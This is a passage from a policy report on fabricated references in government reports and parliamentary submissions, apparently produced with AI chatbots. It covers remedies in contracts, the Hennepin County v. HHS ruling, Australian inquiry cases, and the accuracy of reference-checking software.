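The European rule is the most specific, but it exempts a body from disclosure if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most agencies would say they work this way. ENISA could probably have relied on the exemption for its threat surveys, even though the reviewers missed 26 faulty footnotes in one of them. None of the four rules requires agencies to check references before release.

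### Contract terms

When a consultant writes a report, the agency can make a general duty a term of the contract. The simplest term requires the consultant to disclose any use of AI. Newfoundland and Labrador began to require this of its contractors after the trouble with Deloitte's health workforce plan.

Disclosing AI use does not verify the references, since a contractor can truthfully declare that it used a chatbot and still deliver a list of invented articles. Disclosure also depends on the contractor being honest and knowing what its own staff did. It becomes less informative as more firms use AI, because officials cannot use a declaration that appears in every report to decide which reports need extra care.

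Disclosure has some use if the contractor must say what the AI did. Deloitte Canada said afterwards that it had used AI for a small number of research citations. If the province had known this before publication, it could have checked those citations first. A bare statement that AI "assisted in preparing this report" would not have helped. Contractors can also interpret disclosure very loosely, as the age-assurance contractor did when it counted leftover ChatGPT tags as disclosure.

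A contract could require the firm to prove that it checked its references. With the final draft, the firm would deliver a file that gives, for each reference, a working link or a copy of the work, the passage that supports the text, and the name of the person who read it. An official could then test a sample in an hour or two. The firm would find it hard to complete an entry for a work that does not exist, and compiling the file would also force it to check that each work supports the claim it is cited for. The firm could still use a chatbot to fill in the file, so the official would need to open some of the works.

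Refunds give the contractor a reason to take the other terms seriously. Deloitte repaid part of its fee in Australia, but no refund had been announced in Newfoundland and Labrador by late November 2025, although the faults were similar. A refund clause would establish in advance when the firm must repay. It should state what triggers repayment, because a firm can reasonably object to losing its fee over a wrong page number. A sensible trigger would be a cited work that the firm cannot produce within a few days of a request. Withholding the last instalment until the references passed a check would protect the agency further, since it would not have to recover money already paid.

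No one seems to have tested whether any of these terms reduces false references. Proof of verification is the most promising because it makes someone look for each work before the agency publishes.

### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

In August 2026 a federal judge considered an agency decision based partly on sources that nobody could find. The case concerned the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, for which Congress provided $101 million in 2026. By law, three quarters of the grant money, called Tier 1, pays for replicating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The remaining quarter, Tier 2, pays for developing and testing new ones.

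HHS had tried to redirect the programme in July 2025 with a policy notice, which another judge struck down that October. On 23 June 2026 HHS published the two notices inviting applications for new grants. They required every recipient to teach abstinence and "body literacy", by which HHS meant understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later it terminated nearly all the existing grants, which had two years left to run.

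Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State and two non-profits sued on 14 July. Education Week (2026) identifies the non-profits as Planned Parenthood of the Heartland and the Sexuality Information and Education Council of the United States (SIECUS), which supports sex education programmes but held no grant itself.

The notices cited seven articles about body literacy. Kate Talmor reported in a declaration for the plaintiffs that five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. The other three had not appeared in the journals named, though their titles resembled those of articles in different journals. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued in their opening brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), that these real articles would not have helped HHS anyway. One measured sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners,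 but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make sexual decisions. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility. HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

The plaintiffs inferred that someone had used AI to draft the notices. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that HHS offered no defence of the citations. But in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist" or not to support the text, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" without finding that HHS had used AI.

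#### How the references bore on the legal test

The Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be a mere difference of opinion. The judge may not replace the agency's policy with one the judge prefers, but the agency must act reasonably and explain its decision reasonably.

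The plaintiffs argued that the false references broke the required "rational connection" between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes. Cooper mentioned the references in one sentence, supported by a quotation from Talmor, in a paragraph on why the body literacy requirement was probably unreasonable, but he did not rule on them separately. In the same paragraph, he relied on HHS's admission of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide" and on the lack of any known pregnancy prevention curriculum that met the new requirements. If no such programme exists, none can have been proven effective, as Tier 1 requires, and this would be true even if the seven articles were real.

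Body literacy was only one of the requirements that Cooper thought HHS had probably failed to justify.

| Requirement in the 2026 notices | Cooper's main objections |
|---|---|
| Teach body literacy | Very little evidence; no reason for imposing it on every recipient |
| Teach abstinence | No evidence offered for a universal rule; Congress funds abstinence programmes separately |
| Align with priorities on diversity and "gender ideology" | Terms undefined, so recipients cannot tell how to comply |
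| Avoid content that "normalises" teenage sex | Vague; a pregnancy prevention programme has to discuss sex |
| Warn of the health risks of contraception | Ignores evidence against a link to later infertility |
| Let parents withdraw children from some content | Relies on a ruling about schools, though programmes also run elsewhere |
| Accept two-year grants, with extra points for new applicants | Departs from earlier policy without a stated reason |

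The nonexistent studies almost certainly did not decide the case, although HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) led with them and could easily give that impression. Every other objection in the table would remain without the sentence about them. The ruling is evidence that a judge will count false references against an agency, but it does not establish that a false reference alone makes a decision unlawful. A false reference could matter much more in a case where an agency defends a rule with a single scientific claim and the only sources for that claim are fabricated.

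Another part of Cooper's reasoning may have more effect on how agencies work. A court may review only the reasons that an agency gave when it acted, so Cooper refused to consider the government lawyer's statement at the hearing that not all programmes had to address abstinence or body literacy. Under the same rule, HHS could not defend its notices with better studies found after the case began, though it could still cite studies that were in its files when it issued them. The court had not yet seen the full record. The White House replaced the false references in the children's health assessment within hours, but an agency defending a decision in court cannot substitute sources found later, which gives it a practical reason to check its references before it acts.

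#### What the judge blocked

*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out its new policy, including through the two notices, until a final ruling. HHS could still invite applications again under the earlier rules.

The judge did not restore the terminated grants. K-12 Dive attributes this to doubts about the court's jurisdiction. If the grants count as contracts, only a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, may be able to order the government to pay them. SIECUS was more likely to avoid this problem because it had no agreement with the government, but it had not shown harm serious enough to justify an immediate order.

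The ruling is preliminary. Cooper had to decide only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win, and he worked on a short timetable and largely from evidence that HHS had not contested. He warned that such "tentative conclusions" may change. He also left open whether the policy broke the spending law itself, although parts of it appeared to, and did not consider the plaintiffs' free speech claim. On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the programme's funds, and both sides were still filing papers on that request two weeks later. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists no appeal among the major filings up to 16 September.

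### Whether an agency can check itself

An agency that checks its own references has an interest in finding nothing wrong, particularly if a minister is waiting for the report, and a clearance process is of little use if senior officials can hurry a document through it. Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar, told Reuters that the children's health assessment "could not have been vetted carefully" at such speed and must have been rushed through the standard clearance process (reproduced in Nestle, 2025). She inferred this from the timing and the errors, and the inference is reasonable.

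The response to the errors raises more doubts about self-checking. In *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, Dyer (2025) found that new mistakes entered the assessment as officials replaced the old citations. Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations a Red Flag for Experts* reports that a government spokesman did not answer questions about the lack of correction notes in the updated versions. Without such notes, readers have to compare the versions line by line to learn what changed.

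Independence matters much less for checking whether a cited article exists than for deciding whether a study supports a policy or whether a conclusion still holds without its source. If an agency wrongly says an article exists, any reader can repeat the search and show the error. The other two questions need judgement, and an official who wants to keep the policy may answer them too generously.

George's comparison with financial audits is useful because the auditor is normally not the person who prepared the accounts. An agency could let its own staff check that each reference exists and have someone outside the drafting team read the sources behind the main claims. For a report that will shape national policy, that reader should come from outside the agency. The agency could also publish the results of its check with the report, including a link for each reference and a dated list of later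 corrections. Outsiders discovered the problems in all seven earlier cases, so it makes sense to give them this material at the start.

### The limits of court review

A court has the independence that an agency lacks, and it can order the agency to stop. In *Hennepin County*, the court acted eight weeks after HHS published the notices, which was fast for a court but still late for the people affected. Applications had closed 27 days before the court acted. King County had already submitted a proposal for an abstinence programme to try to meet requirements that Cooper would soon find too vague. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had begun to lay off staff, and King County expected the money for a study already three years under way to run out within two months. The injunction let them compete for new grants but did not restore the old ones.

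Courts also act only when someone sues, and most readers of a faulty report cannot. A plaintiff in a US federal court must show a concrete injury. The counties could do so because they had lost grants and the notices effectively shut their programmes out of the next round. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires a final decision with legal consequences. The children's health assessment imposed nothing on anyone, so a parent who objected to its account of asthma drugs would probably have had no case. South Africa's AI policy was still a draft, and the reports from Deloitte and ENISA gave only advice or information, so all three would probably fail a similar test, regardless of how many of their references were false.

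## Legislatures: checking the evidence that inquiries receive

Courts have even less say over evidence given to a parliament, because parliamentary privilege, the legal protection for what people say and publish in parliamentary proceedings, largely prevents judges from reviewing it. A committee that receives a false reference therefore has to find it itself or rely on outsiders. It also has a harder task than an agency, because anyone can send it evidence and it cannot control how they write it.

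### From a submission to a law

A committee usually starts an inquiry by inviting the public to send written evidence, called submissions. The Australian Senate's Select Committee on Information Integrity on Climate Change and Energy is a useful example because it investigated misinformation and was itself given misinformation in evidence. The introduction to its report, the Australian Senate's *Chapter 1* (2026), gives the timetable. The Senate created the committee on 30 July 2025, and submissions were due by 12 September, 44 days later. The committee accepted and published 243 submissions, held ten days of hearings and had to report by 24 March 2026.

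The Australian Senate's guide for submitters includes a checklist of five questions, none of which is about whether the works cited exist. The questions cover the inquiry's terms of reference, a summary for long submissions, contact details (two questions) and whether the submitter wants the text kept off the internet.

Once a committee publishes a submission, parliamentary privilege generally prevents a company defamed in it from suing. This lets people give frank evidence about powerful organisations, but it also protects false claims, which can look more trustworthy when they appear on a parliament's website.

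The committee's staff then draft a report that cites submissions by number. For example, the committee reported that 35% of Australian audiences who were asked about recent misinformation named climate change or the environment as a topic. The footnote cites page 5 of submission 4, from the University of Canberra research centre that ran the survey. The survey is real, but if a submitter had invented one, the footnote would still lead to a real submission. An existence check that covers only a committee's own footnotes would miss the problem, and a reader would have to check the submission's sources to discover it.

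Committee reports can affect what becomes law. In November 2024 a committee's only recommendation on a bill about online misinformation was to withdraw it, and the Senate agreed. The bill already lacked the votes to pass and the government had given up on it, so the evidence probably made little difference. A committee's account of the evidence could matter much more when a vote is close or members know little about the subject.

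### False claims about consulting firms

In 2023 a group of accounting academics told an inquiry into Australia's consulting industry about several scandals that had never happened. They had used Google's Bard chatbot to find support for tighter regulation. According to *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023), their submission accused KPMG of complicity in underpaying workers at 7-Eleven shops and said that several partners had resigned over it. KPMG's only work for 7-Eleven was a data project. The submission also accused Deloitte of falsifying the accounts of a British cake company that another firm had audited.

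The committee published these claims under privilege. KPMG and Deloitte wrote to complain, and the academics apologised. KPMG's chief executive, Andrew Yates, objected that the academics had relied on AI "without comprehensive fact-checking".

Senator Richard Colbeck raised what was probably the same case at a Senate hearing in 2024. According to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*, he described a submission to a joint parliamentary committee that had to be withdrawn because it contained AI-generated false allegations. He named nobody and mentioned only one wronged party, so this could have been a second case, but the rest of his account fits the consulting inquiry. Colbeck said the secretariats, the small staffs that run committees, had a "clearly limited" capacity to check such claims. The problem was discovered only when the accused party saw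 the published text.

The Senate's clerk, Richard Pye, said at the hearing that the contents had "seemed plausible". He hoped a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant might lead to a way of flagging AI-generated submissions as they arrived. The Department of the Senate's *AI transparency statement* dates the trial to the first half of 2024 and describes the department's current use of AI as limited.

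The worst errors in the submission that Colbeck described were invented events, so someone had to look up whether KPMG partners had resigned over 7-Eleven. A reference checker might not have helped with such errors. Flagging AI-written text would not have solved the problem either, because parts of the submission were sound and a person can use a chatbot to tidy an accurate argument.

### Rainforest Reserves Australia

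The clearest case of false references in submissions involves Rainforest Reserves Australia, a charity that campaigns against wind farms. Its submissions to federal and state inquiries named government authorities and a wind farm that do not exist, and cited scientific articles that the supposed publisher said did not exist. Two US academics called the charity's claims about their work "100% misleading" and "absurd". The *Guardian* investigated the charity in October 2025, and *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI* (Pam, 2025) reproduces the opening of the newspaper's article.

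The charity's submission writer admitted using AI to help write more than 100 submissions to councils and to state and federal governments since August 2024, or about seven a month. Each one takes much less effort to write than before, but a secretariat or planning office still needs about as long to read it.

The charity sent one of its submissions to the misinformation inquiry itself. Downie (2026), in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, writes that the submission described wind farms and cited articles that do not exist. When the media asked about this, the charity sent a 1,500-word reply and later acknowledged that AI had helped write the reply too. Downie, a political scientist at the Australian National University, was a witness at the inquiry and is a critic of groups that oppose climate policy, but the charity's admissions support much of this account.

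Accounts differ on where the nonexistent projects appeared. ABC News (2025) reports that nonexistent projects and agencies appeared in submissions against the since-cancelled Moonlight Range wind farm in Queensland. Both accounts could be right, since one writer made so many submissions.

Senators publicly questioned the charity in November 2025. RenewEconomy's *Sloppy, misleading and funded by whom* reports that they asked about fictitious references and the charity's funding. By then, their committee had already published the submission, and the reporters had already found the faults in it.

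The committee kept the submission on its website and published replies beside it. The Australian Senate's *Appendix 1* lists two "adverse comment" responses, one from the academic Robert Brulle in October 2025 and one from the Australian Conservation Foundation on 17 March 2026, a week before the final report was due. The Australian Greens wrote in their additional comments on the report that the committee had made considerable efforts to let people answer criticism.

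A right of reply works well when a submission attacks a real person who is likely to hear about it. It does little about a fabricated reference, which may draw no complaint. An invented author can't write to the committee, and a real researcher overseas may never learn that an Australian submission has credited them with an article they didn't write.

### The *Guardian*'s count

On 1 September 2026 the *Guardian* published a broader analysis of submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries. Its reporters used a program to extract the references and search for them in Crossref and Google Scholar. They also tested whether DOIs led to the right articles. If at least 20% of a submission's references had no match, they read the document themselves.

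At least 39 submissions to legislative inquiries were found to contain apparently fabricated references, and committees had already cited some of them in their reports. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026), a French-language summary, describes the 39 as documents that either misreport research or invent references. If that wording is exact, slightly fewer than 39 contain a fabricated reference. A committee's citation doesn't prove harm, since the committee may have relied on a different part of the submission.

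For Australian submissions as a whole, 39 is still almost certainly too low, mainly because of the 20% threshold. A submission with 50 references could include nine fabricated ones, or 18%, and nobody would have read it by hand. Most affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references, at most about 5% of an average list. If long submissions follow the same pattern, the threshold missed most of those with fabricated references.

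Short submissions are different, because one fabricated reference in a list of five already reaches 20%. The method is therefore weakest for long documents with many references, which are probably the ones committees cite most for technical claims.

Several other kinds of error could also escape:

- **Invented works with a database entry.** Google Scholar has entries for some nonexistent articles, so they would count as matched.
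- **False facts without a reference.** The program could not detect an imaginary wind farm or an invented resignation unless the submitter had attached a reference to it.
- **Unpublished submissions.** A submitter can ask a committee to keep the text off the internet, and then no reporter can check it.

The threshold is justified because submissions often cite council papers, news articles and company reports that Crossref doesn't cover, so many honest ones have a few unmatched references. Reading every document with a single unmatched reference would have taken far longer and produced mostly false positives. The reporters accepted missing more fabricated references to reduce the risk of a false accusation, which was sensible for a newspaper that had to defend its findings.

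Calculating a rate from the count also requires the number of submissions searched. Thirty-nine would be a large share of the 243 submissions the climate inquiry published, but a small share of those from several years of inquiries.

An Australian National University professor quoted by Pieuvre warned that members of parliament might "make decisions based on evidence that doesn't exist". No law is yet known to have passed because of a fabricated reference in a submission, but such a link would be hard to prove, since members rarely say which evidence persuaded them.

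### What the climate inquiry proposed

The Australian Senate committee responded to AI-written submissions in a single paragraph of its final report. In *Chapter 9*, which contains its conclusions, the committee suggested "there could be value" in a framework to guide submitters on using and disclosing AI. It also raised the idea of penalties for "fraudulent work", to discourage people from sending large numbers of fraudulent submissions to agencies and parliamentary committees.

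The suggestion is not among the committee's 21 recommendations, so the government has less reason to respond to it. The omission is odd, because the committee had itself received false references and questioned the group responsible. The report did not propose checking references before publication.

Penalties for fraud would also miss most fabricated references, because fraud requires an intention to deceive, and most people who copy a chatbot's reference probably don't have one. Penalties might deter someone who knowingly sends invented evidence to dozens of inquiries, but a committee would have to show that the person knew it was invented. A rule requiring submitters to have looked at their sources would be easier to apply.

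### The case for checking and the case against

The argument for checking is strongest when a committee is about to repeat a claim as evidence. Members who weren't on the committee often read only its report and may assume somebody has verified its facts. Ministers and officials can later quote the claim and attribute it to the committee. Once a bill based on the claim has passed, correcting the error may require another bill.

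The main practical objection is that secretariats don't have enough time. In the climate inquiry, the first hearing was 17 days after submissions closed. If all 243 submissions had arrived by the deadline, staff would have had to check about 14 a day, including weekends, to finish before the hearing, while also arranging witnesses. The Greens, who supported the inquiry and wanted to show how hostile its opponents were, said some members received more than ten thousand emails criticising it in one weekend.

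Short deadlines affect submitters too. In a petition on the campaign site GetUp, a campaigner complains that a 2026 federal inquiry into AI gave the public only 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference. The campaigner also thinks the two main parties had already decided the result, but the complaint about time is reasonable. A volunteer facing that deadline has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot for sources and little time to read them.

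There is also a democratic objection to rejecting every submission with a false reference, because committees would lose more ordinary people than professionals. Large companies and lobby groups can pay someone to check a bibliography, but a farmer or a pensioner probably can't. Pye made a related point when he called AI a "facilitative technology" that can help people without the necessary tools bring their views to parliament. The Senate already suggests dictation software to people who can't write a submission.

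Much of what citizens tell committees doesn't depend on references. Bushfire survivors told the climate inquiry how misinformation had divided their communities and families. If a survivor had used a chatbot to organise their account and it had added a reference to an invented article, their experience would still be evidence even though the reference was worthless. The committee warned that silencing debate could further weaken trust in experts and public institutions.

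This is a good reason not to reject submissions automatically, but a weak reason not to check them. A committee can find a false reference, tell the submitter and still read the rest of the submission. It can also distinguish between a resident's account of living near a wind farm and a technical submission that cites published studies as evidence.

### Three ways to check

| Option | When the check happens | What it could catch | Main weakness |
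|---|---|---|---|
| Screen every submission | Before publication | Many fabricated references, including those no committee ever cites | Real but obscure sources also get flagged, and staff must examine them |
| Check only what the report cites | During drafting | False sources behind claims the committee repeats | Members and the press may already have used the submission |
| Ask submitters for a declaration | When they submit | Errors that submitters find when they look again | Depends on honesty and effort |

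Screening every submission protects the public best, because the committee acts before publishing the text on its website. It is also the only one of the three options that could reliably find false references in submissions that never become public. Software can do the first search, but people have to check the references it flags. If 243 submissions had 20 references each and the program wrongly flagged one real reference in 50, staff would have to clear almost 100 false positives. That may be feasible for one inquiry, but a secretariat often runs several at once.

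The second option takes less work because a report uses only a fraction of the references in its submissions. For each factual claim the committee intended to rely on, staff would open the submission, find the cited work and read the relevant passage. This is a claim check, so it would also reveal citations that misstate real work. Drafters could check as they wrote, although the climate inquiry held its last hearing only 12 days before its report was due. Any claim they couldn't trace should be left out of the report or clearly presented as the submitter's opinion.

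By the time a report is being drafted, however, a false reference may already have influenced senators' questions or led to a newspaper headline, and a check at that stage comes too late to prevent this. The consulting firms had to respond as soon as their submission appeared, long before any report could cite it.

A declaration costs almost nothing, but its wording matters. "I have opened every work that I cite" is better than "I used AI", which submitters may be reluctant to admit and which, as in a consultant's contract, reveals little about the references. The better wording covers references from chatbots, colleagues and old reports, and it makes clear what the submitter has to do. Some people would tick the box without checking, but others would discover that an article doesn't exist. A committee could also treat a repeated false declaration more seriously than an honest mistake.

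A notice beside the declaration could explain why this matters. In England, South Oxfordshire District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in submissions* tells residents that AI can help with structure, grammar and accessibility but may produce inaccurate or incomplete material. It is not a parliamentary rule, but committees could easily adapt it.

The second option, combined with a declaration, is probably best. The committee would spend its limited staff time on the claims it intends to repeat, and submitters would do the first check on everything else. An automatic search on the submission page would add protection if it showed submitters their unmatched references and let them correct or explain each one. It shouldn't block the submission, because some unmatched references will be real.

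Committees would also need a rule for false references found after publication. Removing a defamatory allegation protects its target, as in the consulting case. If a fabricated reference defames no one, adding a dated note to the submission is better than removing it, because readers can still see what the committee received and which evidence to ignore. Keeping submissions public can also help outsiders find errors elsewhere, such as those in the age-assurance report.

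## How reference-checking software works and how often it is wrong

An agency or committee secretariat that checks references will almost certainly use software for the first search, because nobody can look up thousands of titles by hand. Most checkers follow similar steps. They extract the reference list, split each reference into fields, look up the DOI, search bibliographic databases and score how closely the best record matches. Some then search the web for references they have not matched. A person has to judge the doubtful cases. A mistake at any step can make a real reference look fabricated or let a fabricated one through.

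Two hypothetical references show where the mistakes happen. Suppose again that M. Lindqvist and K. Osei published "Nitrate loss from drained peat" in the *Journal of Wetland Chemistry* in 2019. A chatbot produces a hybrid reference that credits them with "Nitrate loss from drained farmland" in the same journal in 2021, and attaches the DOI of the 2019 article. Suppose also that a regional water authority put a report called *Review of Drainage Charges* on its website in 2014, and that the report has no DOI and is not listed in any bibliographic database. A good checker should flag the hybrid and pass a reference to the report.

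### From a PDF to separate fields

A PDF file records where each character sits on the page, but often not where one reference ends and the next begins, so software has to work that out from the layout. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a widely used extraction program, frequently failed when a reference list ran over several pages. From some papers with 50 references, it recovered only about ten. A fabricated reference among the other 40 would go unchecked.

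Bad extraction also produces false positives. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* corrects an earlier audit in which software had labelled 939 references in AI survey papers as phantoms. None of the 939 was fabricated. When they were traced back to the papers' source files, 652 led to the cited work, and 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions. One cause was a faulty rule for recognising DOIs. Where the PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the software treated the text that followed as part of the DOI and looked up the result, which did not exist.

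The checker next splits each reference into fields such as author, title, journal and year. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses a small model that gives each word one of 18 labels. Other tools use a large language model. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a model may split the same reference differently between runs, which can change the final verdict.

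The hybrid reference follows the usual format for a journal article, so software can easily split it into its parts. The water authority's report is harder to split because it has no personal author and no journal. Software might mistake the authority for a publisher, or include its name in the title and then search for a title that doesn't exist.

### Looking the work up

If a reference has a DOI, the checker can retrieve its registered title and compare that with the cited title. The comparison is essential because the hybrid's DOI leads to a real article. In the corrected audit of AI surveys, two of the thirteen fabricated references carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. A tool that only tested whether the identifier worked would have confirmed both.

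Many genuine references have no DOI. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that this is one reason screening is harder than it looks. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how well a DOI check works by itself. The test set has 2,526 references, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error, from a dead DOI to a completely invented paper. On the main public part of the set, the check found 21.8% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real ones.

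The next step is to search by title, and the tools differ a great deal in coverage. HalluCiteChecker compares titles with stored copies of three databases that mostly cover computing, mathematics and physics. It needs no internet connection, so a reviewer can use it without sending a confidential manuscript to an outside company. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which cover all subjects, and Hallucinator adds PubMed and several more. A search for the hybrid's title returns the 2019 article as the nearest record, while a search for the report returns nothing or something unrelated.

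The significance of a failed search depends on where the reference came from. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* covers 143 DOIs from chatbot answers in which nothing could be verified, and all of them were missing from both Crossref and the DOI registry. "Not found" is therefore strong evidence of fabrication for references taken straight from a chatbot, but weaker evidence for those in published reference lists. The corrected audit examined 138 references that its second round of searches had failed to find, and only seven were fabricated. Most of the rest were real articles or grey literature (material that organisations issue outside ordinary publishing, such as agency reports, theses and web pages).

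### Scoring the match

Writers abbreviate titles and drop subtitles, so a checker has to allow inexact matches. Sakai and colleagues count the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, divide by the length of the longer title, and subtract the result from 1. Changing "peat" to "farmland" takes seven edits, and the longer title has 34 characters, so the hybrid scores 1 − 7/34, or 0.79. Their tool accepts matches that score 0.9 or above, so it would flag the hybrid.

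Neralla and colleagues combine three scores, each out of 100:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The tool labels a reference "verified" if S is at least 80, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. If the hybrid's title scores 79, and its authors and journal match the 2019 article completely, S is 47.4 + 25 + 15, or 87.4, so the tool would label a nonexistent article "verified". The formula does not include the year, which is the only other detail that could have shown that the reference was fabricated.

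This tool performs better than the example suggests because chatbots usually get the authors wrong. The team ran it on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS 2025 papers. It labelled 66 likely hallucinated and 28 partial, and verified the other six. The fabricated titles were often close to real ones, with an average score of 62, but the average author score among the references labelled likely hallucinated was 3.5. A checker that compared only titles would therefore have passed many more of the fabrications.

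Comparing authors helps only if the title search finds the right work. In the corrected audit, the comparison exposed just two of the nine hybrids. For five others, the chatbot or the careless author had changed the title so much that the search didn't find the real paper.

Reference-checking software also generates false alarms. Denny and colleagues examined by hand 828 references in computing education papers whose author lists seemed not to match the publisher's record. In 229 cases the reference in the PDF was correct and the publisher's record was garbled. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were reports by working groups and task forces, which people cite in many ways. Only 225 had a real error in the author list, most often a missing name.

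A simple extra rule would have caught the hybrid. The corrected audit accepts a match only if every substantive word in the cited title has a close counterpart in the record's title, and "farmland" has none. This rule is a better safeguard than a higher cut-off, which would also reject titles with small typing errors.

A checker that notices the mismatch may still be unable to classify it. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a tool with three labels: "exact", "minor" for a real work with some wrong details, and "major" when no sufficiently similar work exists. The hybrid could be labelled "minor" or "major". The reference doesn't show whether someone garbled the title of the 2019 article or invented a second article.

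### Web search and human review

RefChecker, a free tool, has a further stage for references that remain suspicious. According to Russinovich's documentation, *RefChecker*, the tool sends a reference to this stage if the databases do not contain it, its DOI leads to a different paper, its web address fails, or, for references with at least three authors, fewer than 60% of the authors match. A language model then searches the web for a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list does not count, which is sensible because authors copy fabricated references from each other. If the model finds a page, the software compares the details again. RefChecker finally rates fabrication as likely, unlikely or uncertain.

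The hybrid reaches this stage because of its DOI. The search finds only the 2019 article, so RefChecker should rate the hybrid as likely fabricated. The water authority's report passes if the authority still has it online. If the authority has merged with another or rebuilt its website, the search may find only documents that cite the report. RefChecker could then rate a real report as likely fabricated.

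Letting a model search more doesn't always make it more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, working from memory, caught 83.7% of bad references but also flagged 41.1% of real ones. With up to five database lookups per reference, it caught 96.7% of the bad ones but flagged 47.8% of the real ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. Results were far better when conventional software settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a model. The best such combination caught 99.0% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on performance, since they developed the software together with the test.

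In the last step, a person checks references with a search engine. In the corrected audit, 326 references reached this step and 13 turned out to be fabricated. The reviewer had to recognise 79 items as grey literature and find 19 real works that were missing from the databases.

### The GESIS test of five tools

Badalova and Mayr of GESIS, a German social science institute, published an independent comparison of five free tools in July 2026. They checked 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand and judged 71 sound and 33 problematic. "Problematic" covered incorrect titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs, works they could not verify and errors about whether a work had been published, so some were reference errors rather than fabrications.

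The false-positive rate in the table is the share of sound references that a tool flagged.

| Tool | Problematic references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% | 75% |
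| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but just 32 of its 68 flags were correct. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. HalRef's precision was no better than the 32% a program would get by flagging every reference.

The test is far too small to rank the tools. RefChecker and CheckIfExist differ by one problem found and two false alarms. A single document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problems, so one unusual reference list could have shaped all the results. Even if the 71 sound references were a random sample, Hallucinator's actual false-positive rate could be from about 29% to 51%. The test is stronger evidence that every tool often flags sound references. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 20 of 71, would be very unlikely if that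 tool wrongly flagged fewer than about one in five sound references in documents like these.

The test conditions may have put some tools at a disadvantage. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of the ACL conferences, and HalluCiteChecker's three databases are of little use for reference lists outside computing and physics. RefChecker separates errors, minor warnings and likely fabrications, and Badalova and Mayr do not specify which labels they counted as a flag. If they counted warnings, a one-year difference in date would have been a false alarm even though RefChecker had not labelled the reference a likely fabrication. Russinovich and colleagues deliberately ignored such differences when they used RefChecker to audit conference papers.

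### Why developers report better results

Developers usually report much better results than this from their own tests. Shi and colleagues tested their checker, CiteAudit, on two sets of references, one with errors they had planted and one they had collected from real manuscripts. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, later ran a newer tool on the second set. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports a test of the tool CiteTracer on fabrications that the organisers of ICLR 2026 had confirmed. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, give the figures for the software behind the *Lancet* audit.

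| Test | References | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, planted errors (Shi and colleagues) | 2,500 bad, 3,586 real | 94.7% | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| CiteAudit, real manuscripts (Shi and colleagues) | 467 bad, 2,889 real | 74.9% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| CiteAnchor, the same manuscripts (Tong and colleagues) | 467 bad, 2,889 real | 87.5% | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| CiteTracer, ICLR 2026 (*Source or It Didn't Happen*) | 807 bad, none real | Not measurable | 98.6% | Not measurable |
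| *Lancet* audit (Topaz and colleagues) | 500 entries checked | 91% | Not measured | About 4 in a million |

A test with no real references, such as the one on ICLR's confirmed fabrications, can measure only recall, so a program that flagged every reference would score 100%. Neralla and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their test on 100 fabrications.

Precision also depends heavily on the proportion of bad references in the test. Bad references make up 41% of CiteAudit's planted set and 14% of the set from real manuscripts. When there are fewer bad references to find, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, even if the false-positive rate stays the same. If CiteAudit's false-positive rate had stayed at 3.8%, its precision would still have fallen from 94.7% to about 80%. The GESIS documents contained 32% problematic references, so the mix can't explain the low precision of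 the tools tested on them, which flagged far more real references.

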